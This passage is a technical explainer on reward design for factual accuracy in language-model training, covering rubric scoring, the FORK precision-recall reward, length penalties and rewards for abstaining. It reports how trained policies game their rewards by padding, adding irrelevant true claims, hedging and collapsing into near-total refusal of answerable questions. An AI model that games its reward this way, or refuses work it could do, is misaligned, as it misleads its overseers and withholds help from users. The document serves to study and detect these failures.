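Statistics computed without the correct verdicts can't replace these checks. Zhu computed a standard measure of how consistently the checklist items ranked the answers, and got 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from the correct ones. The figure mostly reflected the set of answers, so a developer could have learned almost nothing about the judge from it.

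The tests also need repeating during training, with fresh answers from the policy. A judge that marks the untrained model's answers accurately may do much worse once the policy has learned what the judge accepts. Each time, people should recheck a sample of the highest-scoring answers, including some that received no penalty, since the judge may have missed errors in them.

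## Scoring false claims that no item anticipated

A rubric author can list the facts that a good answer about Challenger should contain, but not every false claim a policy might generate. Even if the rubric has items that penalize the engine and heat-shield claims, an answer that blames lightning loses no points.

Alternatively, a judge can start from the answer instead of the key and decide whether each claim in the answer is true. The rubric's author then doesn't have to predict errors, and the lightning claim counts against an answer just as the engine claim does.

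### From FActScore to FORK

Researchers first used this approach to test models. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, which breaks a biography written by a language model into short factual statements and checks each one against Wikipedia. It then reports the biography's precision, which is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports.

A model can get perfect precision by making one safe statement, so later tests added recall, the share of the expected facts that an answer covers. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes a 2024 method that assumed a target number of facts for each answer, based on how many claims a collection of models typically made. The paper replaces that number with a list of facts extracted from documents about the question, each weighted by how relevant and central it is.

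Rubric training developed in the opposite order. A rubric made of true statements already measures recall, and what it lacks is precision. Ryu and colleagues add precision in a reward they call FORK, which scores an answer in six steps:

1. **Split the answer.** A language model divides it into units of about one sentence and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
2. **Mark the rubric as usual.** The weighted share of items that the answer meets is its recall.
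3. **Share out credit.** Each item the answer meets has one unit of credit, whatever its weight. The judge picks out the sentences that address the item, and they split the credit equally. If two sentences both report the cold morning, each gets half.
4. **Decide which sentences are needed.** The judge sets a minimum credit for this particular answer. It can be low when the question calls for a long list. The judge's instructions also tell it to look for later sentences that only repeat earlier ones.
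5. **Check the facts.** Separately, the judge decides whether each sentence is correct. One error makes the whole sentence incorrect.
6. **Combine the results.** Precision $P$ is the share of all sentences that are both needed and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the two count equally, and the result is called F1. A larger $\beta$ gives recall more influence.

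The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. An answer that consists of one correct sentence about the O-ring has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. Their simple average is 0.6, but F1 is 0.33. When Ryu and colleagues trained a policy on the simple average instead of F1, its precision was 2.1 points higher but its recall was 6.3 points lower.

### FORK on the Challenger answers

Suppose that each true statement and each false claim takes one sentence, and that Answer B also contains three sentences of padding. The four answers then score as follows:

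| Answer | Sentences | Needed and correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C ("I don't know") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 |

A now beats B without any item about engines or heat shields. If A also blamed lightning, its score would fall to 0.67.

However, A's lead depends on B's padding. Without those three sentences, B would have a precision of 5/7 and an F1 of 0.83, and would come first again despite its two false causes. The padded B also beats A, by 0.72 to 0.71, if recall is given slightly more weight ($\beta = 1.25$, a setting that Ryu and colleagues also used). D still scores far above "I don't know".

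FORK penalizes every false claim, but only slightly. Adding the engine claim to a perfect five-sentence answer lowers F1 from 1 to 0.91, while a penalty item worth −4 would lower an ordinary score from 1 to 0.6. The drop in F1 is even smaller for longer answers.

The incentive to guess is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a rubric has $M$ items of equal weight, and an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $k$ are correct and each meet a different item. Then $P = k/n$, $R = k/M$, and

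$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n + M}$$

Now the policy considers one more sentence, which has a probability $p$ of being correct and meeting a new item. The expected score becomes $2(k+p)/(n+M+1)$, which is an improvement when

$$p > \frac{k}{n+M} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

For Answer A, any claim with more than a 37.5% chance of being right and needed is worth adding. The threshold never exceeds 50% and is lower for worse answers. At an F1 of 0.375, the average for the medical policy trained with FORK, it is about 19%. FORK therefore discourages wild guesses on every subject, but it encourages a weak policy to make claims that are probably false.

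### The medical experiment

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 12,519 medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge during training, and GPT-5.4 scored the trained policies on 1,391 other prompts. GPT-5.4 also compared each policy's answers with the original model's, without access to the rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Length in characters |
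|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with new items written during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Coverage, with heavier absence-based items | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage, with two general items | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference against an untrained answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
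| F1, with faults listed before training | 38.0 | 35.1 | 20.7% | 6,748 |
| F1, with faults listed during training | 36.8 | 39.3 | 14.3% | 6,699 |
| F1, asking directly whether each sentence is needed | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The standard reward raised recall by 13 points and nearly halved precision. FORK kept about three-quarters of the gain in recall, and its precision ended above the untrained model's. At $\beta = 1.25$ it matched the standard reward's recall (35.8) with a precision of 49.0. (The paper's abstract gives the win rate before FORK as 10.6%, but that figure belongs to the method of adding items during training.)

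The same medical policies showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, where FORK won 74.1% of comparisons and the standard reward won 7.1%. Their recall was almost equal. The standard reward did less damage in science, where precision fell from 41.8 to 33.5 and the policy won 38.6% of comparisons. FORK, at $\beta = 1.25$, reached a precision of 45.1 and won 61.5%.

In the two rows with listed faults, a language model wrote prohibitions for each prompt, such as not explaining a mechanism that the question didn't ask about, and the judge applied them to every sentence. These versions had much lower precision than FORK, even when the model wrote a new list at every training step.

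The win rates need some caution because the policy trained on the standard reward had partly broken down. In one published example, it answers a question about allergies and coughing, signs off with "Stay well!", and then restarts the answer more than once. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts and got answers of 5,778 characters, so some of FORK's advantage here may come from avoiding repetition that another training set-up would not have produced.

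The win rates also depend heavily on the instructions to the judge. With different instructions, the version with faults listed before training won 88.6% of comparisons instead of 20.7%, and FORK won 84.8% instead of 68.0%. Ryu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for the coverage rewards.

FORK's factual correctness ended slightly below the untrained model's, as described earlier, so its wins don't show that its answers became more accurate. On the same seven-point scales, completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06, which probably explains why its answers were preferred.

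### Two attempts to rebalance an ordinary rubric

The rows for heavier absence-based items and for two general items show the most direct tests so far of putting more weight on faults. In both, precision was about the same as with the standard reward.

In the reweighting test, the judge identified the absence-based items while marking an answer and set a new weight for each. It was told to make the penalty for violating such an item at least as large as the score the answer could gain by meeting more presence-based items. The paper does not report the new weights.

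Reweighting can only strengthen items already in the rubric. Absence-based items hold 8.6% of the weight in RubricHub, and some of them have nothing to do with truth. Tripling their weights would raise that share to about 22% but change nothing for a prompt whose rubric has no such items. Under the instructions, an item counted as absence-based if any part of it forbade something, even if it mostly asked for content, so some of the extra weight may have rewarded content.

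Long answers make this problem worse because, if every rollout runs to 9,000 characters, nearly all of them will probably fail an item such as "contains no incorrect statements". GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so an item that they all fail doesn't change their relative rewards, whatever its weight.

The weights may also have added noise. The judge chose them separately for each answer, partly by how much harm the violation did or would have done. Suppose two rollouts each earn 10 of 20 points for content and avoid the same fault. If the judge gives that fault a weight of 5 for one rollout and 20 for the other, the rollouts score 15/25 and 30/40, or 0.60 and 0.75. GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other although they are equally good. An author who wants heavier penalties should set them once per prompt, so that every rollout is scored with the same key.

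The other test added two general items to every rubric. One required the answer to contain nothing unnecessary, and the other required every claim to be correct and supported. Each item gets a single verdict for the whole answer, so a policy that cuts its errors from ten to two earns no more reward from them. The items also had little influence if their weights were average, because two items among about 28 carry only 7% of the total weight.

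A comparison within the table suggests that the problem was how the two standards were scored, not the standards themselves. When the judge applied nearly the same standards to each sentence, and F1 combined the result with recall, precision was 47.7 instead of 27.6 and the policy won 44.0% of comparisons instead of 4.3%. Each error now counted individually, and precision as a whole had far more influence on the reward. Ryu and colleagues did not test these two changes separately.

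Neither attempt provides much evidence about well-targeted false-statement items, because nobody read the policy's answers to find a common false claim and then penalized it. If a third of the answers blamed an exploding engine, for example, a penalty for that claim would apply to some rollouts but not others in most groups. The results do suggest that an author can't fix a one-sided rubric by multiplying its few weak items or by adding a sentence about accuracy at the end.

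### Needed is not the same as true

FORK's precision counts a true but unnecessary sentence the same as a false one. In a sample of 40 untrained answers, FORK classified 51% of the sentences as unnecessary. A policy could therefore raise its precision substantially by cutting unnecessary sentences, without correcting any errors. No version of the experiment scored correctness alone, so it is unclear how much the correctness and necessity requirements each contributed.

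Removing the necessity test would create a different loophole, because an answer could raise its share of correct sentences by adding harmless true ones. Without its padding, Answer B has seven sentences, and five of them (71%) are correct. Adding thirteen true remarks about Florida and the space programme would raise that share to 90% without removing either of its two false causes.

Deducting a fixed amount for each false sentence would avoid this, because padding couldn't dilute the deduction. A rubric author could also deduct more for a wrong cause than for a wrong date. This method would combine FORK's broad coverage with the fixed deduction of a penalty item, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

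Gaps in the rubric also affect the necessity test. If the rubric's author forgot to include an item on a drug's danger in pregnancy, a true warning about it counts as padding. FORK then lowers the score of an answer that includes the warning, whereas the standard reward would only give the warning no credit.

### Whether the judge knows the facts

Unlike a penalty item that names a false statement, a sentence-by-sentence check doesn't give the judge a specific error to look for, so its accuracy depends on the judge's own knowledge. FORK's judge checks facts without looking anything up. On 40 untrained answers, its correctness verdicts had a correlation of 0.70 with the majority view of three frontier models, compared with 0.35 for the smallest of the five candidate judges.

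Many claims are hard to settle even with documents. Jafari and colleagues checked the claims of six models on three kinds of question against material retrieved for each question. In every case, the most common verdict was that the evidence didn't support the claim, and contradictions were much rarer. A judge that treats unconfirmed claims as false will penalize obscure truths, but treating them as true would leave fabricated claims unpenalized. FORK's instructions let the judge mark claims it can't confirm, such as exact figures, as "uncertain". Precision counts only correct sentences, so "uncertain" verdicts presumably lower it.

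Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a related reward in which the judge had a source document for half of the 4,000 training prompts. It gave half the reward for an answer with no unsupported sentence at all, 40% for covering the rubric, and 10% for beating an answer from the untrained model. The results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four tests of long factual answers, were:

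| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved both support and coverage, and did so again on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Longer answers could account for the entire drop in support under the coverage-only reward. If claims fail independently, the untrained model's figures imply that about 9% of its claims were unsupported. At that rate, only 3% of answers with 36 claims would be free of unsupported sentences, and the policy trained on coverage did better than that. This agrees with the finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that training mainly increased the number of claims, not the share that were false.

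Checking helped where the facts were available. On questions that came with a document, the combined reward raised the share of fully supported answers from about 44% to 58%. On biographies written from memory, fewer than 1% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported after training, whichever reward the team used. The trained Llama policies mostly did better, but how much better depended on the judge. For one Llama policy, Gemini 3 Flash rated 16% of the biographies fully supported, while GPT-OSS-120B rated 41% fully supported.

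### Precision within a checklist

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to an ordinary rubric. They sampled eight answers to each question from the model they were about to train, extracted the claims, and checked them against Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist. During training, a judge labels each fact on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. This gives two scores:

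$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent} + \text{contradicted} + \text{missing}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent} + \text{contradicted}}$$

Calling the launch morning warm therefore lowers precision, while leaving out the weather lowers only recall. But the claim that an engine exploded doesn't contradict anything on the Challenger list, so an answer can include it alongside the O-ring and still get a perfect precision score.

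Li and colleagues therefore add a truthfulness reward. A small model, trained on claims that Wikipedia had supported or refuted, scores every claim in the answer, and the reward includes the average. Leaving it out shows how far a checklist can go by itself. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B on two tests of long factual answers, with the share of claims that outside sources supported as precision:

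| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.1 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 68.5 |
| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 68.1 | 55.2 | 77.6 | 70.4 |

The checklist-only version gave precision within the list twice the weight of recall, yet precision over the whole answer fell slightly. This is some of the best evidence that penalties tied to listed facts don't deter false claims elsewhere in an answer. It probably exaggerates the problem, however, because the checklist contains only facts that the model had already stated correctly. A policy seldom contradicts what it knows, so the penalty rarely applied. It would apply more often if the items were based on the policy's actual mistakes.

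The truthfulness model was trained on claims that the original model made, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approach could reinforce that model's mistakes. They designed the approach to draw out information a policy already contains, not to add new information.

The main advantage of using the checklist and the truthfulness model is speed. They took 127 seconds per training step, after a one-time preparation of about 20 hours, while a reward based on FActScore took 1,056 seconds and needed about 52 searches per answer. FORK needs no searches either, but it uses five separate prompts to split the answer, mark the rubric, match items to sentences, set the threshold and check facts. A group of 16 rollouts therefore takes at least 80 language model calls, compared with 16 for an ordinary rubric.

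Li and colleagues' results also partly address the concern that FORK has been tested only on a policy with seven billion parameters. Their combined reward raised LongWiki precision from 35.9 to 48.7 with a model of that size, and from 45.3 to 53.2 with a 32-billion-parameter model. Frontier models have far more factual knowledge, and nobody has published a comparable test on one. They may make fewer errors for a fact check to remove, but they can still pad their answers. The next section discusses a different problem with rewards based on truthfulness or precision alone.

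### Charging for length

Developers who can't afford to check every claim sometimes adjust for length instead. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets out the formula used with HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' questions. If $s$ is the rubric score on a scale where full marks are 1, and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

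An answer of 4,400 characters, about the average for KMed-31B, loses 7 points out of 100. An answer of 9,195 characters, the average under the standard reward in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, would lose 21. On HealthBench Hard, the report uses a rate nearly three times as high. *InclusionMed* (2026), which ranks medical models, also uses length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional.

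The length adjustment reduces the gain from padding and needs no judge, but it penalizes true and false statements of the same length equally. A 50-character sentence loses about 0.15 points out of 100 whether it is about an exploding engine or the O-ring. If the sentence meets an item worth several points, the penalty hardly matters. As a reward, the adjustment would mostly discourage extra text that no item asks for, including the false claims in it. It would do little against a short, confident answer that gives the wrong cause.

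*InclusionMed* also uses a more precise check that still takes fairly little work. In its set of 312 diagnostic cases, an answer counts as perfect only if its main diagnosis is right and the case supports every other diagnosis it gives. The judge doesn't need a list of wrong diagnoses, and it checks only the diagnoses rather than every sentence. A training rubric could apply the same check to the claims that matter most. For Challenger, the judge could list every cause that the answer gives for the accident and compare each with the Rogers Commission's findings. An answer that blamed the engine, the heat shield or lightning would then fail, even though none of these causes is in the key.

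## Checking that the penalty has not taught silence or hedging

If a rubric only rewards true statements, a policy gains by guessing. But if it only penalizes false ones, a policy can get the highest possible score without saying anything useful, because an answer that asserts nothing can't assert anything false.

Suppose the Challenger key had only its two false-statement items, worth −4 each. The table compares that key with precision (the share of an answer's claims that are true) and with the balanced key, which has five true statements and both penalties.

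| Answer | Penalties only | Precision | Balanced key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five true statements | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five, plus the exploding engine | −4 | 83% | 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | no claims | 0 |
| "Challenger launched from Florida with seven astronauts aboard" | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| "The cause may have been an engine, a seal or the heat shield" | 0 | depends on the judge | 0 |

With penalties alone, the last three answers tie with the perfect one and beat a complete answer that contains one error. The remark about Florida also has perfect precision, although it doesn't answer the question. The vague answer mentions both false causes but doesn't assert either, so neither penalty applies.

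The balanced key gives all three evasive answers zero. A policy that gets the facts right can score much higher, but one that often gets them wrong may still score better by evading.

### What a reward for precision does

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fact-seeking questions with several versions of a reward. A language model extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against web search results. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims had support, the full reward was

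$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,[\text{judge prefers the answer to a reference model's}]$$

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
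| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper warns that a reward for precision leads to shorter, less detailed answers, but this didn't happen with the precision term alone, and the number of supported claims rose. The "+1" in the denominator probably explains this, because it gives an answer consisting of one true claim a score of only 0.5 and an answer consisting of nine true claims 0.9.

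The policy's answers became less relevant instead. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a policy replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term made this worse, producing the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate, because the answers contained more general statements that were true but irrelevant. The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points.

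In an independent replication, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five methods and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. With the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general fact-seeking instructions, roughly a tenth of the published gains. Supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on the general instructions, whereas the original study reported increases.

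This run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It shows that a short run training few weights doesn't produce the gains, but not that the full training fails. The run also left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it gave similar results.

Amatya and colleagues also found that the average reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. However, the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit this in 400 steps. A relevance filter removed about 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from the trained policy's.

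*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a stricter reward, which gave an answer 1 if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. After training, Qwen3-8B's biographies averaged 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were ones the checker couldn't support. Its AlpacaEval score stayed at about 54, while a reward for the share of supported claims lowered it from 54.7 to 42.2.

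This stricter reward gives "I don't know" the maximum score, so something else must have kept the policy from defaulting to that answer. One safeguard was the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. When this penalty was weaker, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers. The team also stopped training if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

### Shorter and vaguer captions

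A reward for completeness doesn't always prevent short answers. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to caption images, with rewards for correct claims, for covering the content of a reference caption, and for clear language. Average caption length still fell from 131 to 81, and a combined score for correctness and completeness fell from 43.3 to 39.0. The team suspects that the model was shortening its captions to avoid errors.

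An upper limit on length didn't help, since captions still averaged 80. The team then withheld the language reward from captions less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Average length rose to 203 and the combined score to 52.0. Raising the upper limit to three times the reference length improved the combined score slightly, to 54.0, but captions did much worse in comparisons of overall quality.

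A minimum length could easily encourage padding. Ye and colleagues reduced this risk by counting a claim as correct only if a person could point to what it describes in the image. Without that rule, the policy filled its captions with remarks about calm, balance and the beauty of nature.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows how heavier penalties can increase omissions. A judge compared each caption with a reference, checked the differences against the image, and rated each error's severity on three levels. The team varied how much more the serious errors counted:

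| Weights, from least to most severe | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With the heaviest weights, false claims fell by 39%, but missing facts nearly doubled. Omissions also counted as errors in this reward, so a penalty on false claims alone might increase omissions more.

The same project treated hedging as a way to avoid penalties. Its judge counted phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B" as errors when the image was clear. The training code also multiplied the reward by

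$$e^{-c\,\max(0,\;n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

where $n$ is the number of vague phrases in the caption, $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that grows with its length, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The allowance leaves room for some honest doubt. But counting phrases can't distinguish evasion from a "possibly" that correctly warns the reader.

### How to score "I don't know"

For questions with short answers, a reward can treat a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention as three separate outcomes. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and tried several values for abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$ points, answering pays when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult:

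| Points for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the value of abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points but lowered correct answers by a further 6.1 points.

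With abstentions worth 0, the policy mostly abstained when it should have. On a subset that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5% of the questions and got the rest wrong. On school mathematics, which was not part of its training, it abstained on only 2.7%. A rival method, which taught the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had always missed, abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics questions, even though the original model had answered 83% of them correctly.

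Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 67%. In four of their training runs, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. However, a run with an initial round of supervised training and a lower learning rate kept refusals near 0.2%.

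On a test of 500 short factual questions, KnowRL's released model gave two correct answers, down from nine, and its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Its score still rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because the score excluded refusals.

### How a policy stops answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied how this kind of collapse happens. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between answering and refusing at the start of each reply. Wrong answers lost points and refusals scored zero. Enough of the training questions were hard that answering all of them would lose points on average.

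Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on a separate set of 500 easier questions. The model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right when forced to answer. When the team removed the rewards from the hard training questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the pressure to refuse them had come from the hard questions.

A policy that almost never answers produces few answers for training to reward. Che and colleagues show that the KL penalty's pull back toward answering weakens at the same rate. The average reward still rises toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress. A seven-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

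Under GRPO, the size of the penalty stops mattering when only one rollout in a group answers and the rest abstain. In a group of 16, that rollout's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Training then encourages any answer more than 50% likely to be right, although a 9-point penalty should require 90%.

Other results suggest that collapse isn't inevitable. When Wei and colleagues tested the Qwen model without retrieved documents, it initially got 48.1% of questions wrong and 30.6% right. After training, it abstained on about two-thirds of the questions but still got 24.9% right. Che and colleagues gave their models an explicit option to refuse and did not test free-text refusals, which may behave differently.

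Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence separately. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence, and developers decide afterwards how much confidence an answer needs before users see it. This raised both accuracy and the share of questions answered, but they tested it only on short questions with checkable answers.

Before training, a rubric author can check whether the penalty would reward silence by comparing a blank answer's score with those of the policy's usual answers. In the four-answer Challenger group, a 4-point penalty gives "I don't know" an advantage of −0.28. A 10-point penalty lowers the scores of B and D enough to raise that advantage to +0.59, so training would reinforce "I don't know". The advantage is zero at a 5-point penalty, where "I don't know" scores the group's average. If a blank answer scores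 above average on many prompts, the penalties are probably too heavy for what the policy knows.

### A test for the trained policy

The following test compares the trained policy with the untrained model on new prompts. No one has validated it as a whole, but each part addresses a failure described above. *Rubric Dropout* repeats its own checks every 20 training steps, but the collapse that Che and colleagues observed took only ten, so the first check here should come before step 20.

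1. **Count correct and incorrect claims per answer.** A percentage alone can hide a fall in both. Use the same checker and sources throughout, because Amatya and colleagues found that checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points. Report answers with no claims separately. One policy in their study often gave one-word answers, and leaving out those with no claims raised its precision from 10% to 78%. People should also recheck some rejected claims. In a human audit, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

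2. **Measure coverage of essential facts.** Take the facts from reliable sources, not from the training rubric. Weight them by importance, as Jafari and colleagues do, so that omitting the O-ring costs more than omitting the commission's name.

3. **Measure abstention on answerable and unanswerable questions.** Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and treated it as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. Questions about invented events can serve as foils. Then make the policy guess where it abstained. On one set of obscure factual questions, the policy trained by Chen, Asai and colleagues abstained 55.2% of the time. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost knowledge. Among questions it chose to answer, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

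4. **Count hedges, and check whether they are informative.** Rewrite a sample of hedged claims as plain statements and check them. If they are true as often as the claims the policy stated plainly, the hedges tell the reader nothing.

5. **Ask judges who haven't seen the rubric which answers they prefer.** They should not include the training judge, and people should check a sample of the comparisons.

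The measurements should be read together:

| Pattern | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Essential facts covered | Abstentions and hedges | Preference without the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | up | up | level or up | level or down | down |
| Irrelevant truths | level or up | level or down | level or down | level | down |
| Silence | down | down | down | more abstentions on answerable questions | down |
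| Hedging | fewer plain ones | fewer plain ones | down | more hedges, even on known facts | down |
| Real improvement | level or up | down | level or up | up mainly where the policy would be wrong | level or up |

The biographies from Chen, Asai and colleagues come closest to real improvement, since correct claims held steady while unsupported ones fell sharply. The policy trained for precision and detail shows the pattern expected when a model adds true but irrelevant claims. A developer comparing the versions only on their claims would have chosen this one.

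### What to change in the key

If the policy is inventing claims, use the drafting procedure described earlier to add items against the false statements it makes most often.

If the policy has gone silent, the largest penalties should be reduced, or essential facts given more weight, until its usual answers outscore a blank one on most prompts. Adding more questions that the policy can answer should also help. If it has almost stopped answering, training should return to an earlier checkpoint before the key is changed, because otherwise the new key will have few answers to score.

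To discourage irrelevant truths, the reward can credit only claims that help answer the question, or it can include a comparison of overall quality. A judge should apply any rule against padding to each sentence, because a single verdict on the whole answer had little effect in tests by Ryu and colleagues.

Rewording the items in the key can discourage hedging. The O-ring item can require the answer to name the seal as the cause, not as one of several possibilities. The engine item can apply to any answer that "states or suggests" an explosion, except one that mentions the theory to reject it. Ryu and colleagues' general item on accuracy also forbids "overconfident" claims. A key that includes that rule needs another against needless vagueness, or the policy can raise its score by qualifying everything. The rule against vagueness should apply only to facts that the policy usually gets right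 when forced to guess, because a wider rule would teach it to sound certain when it isn't.
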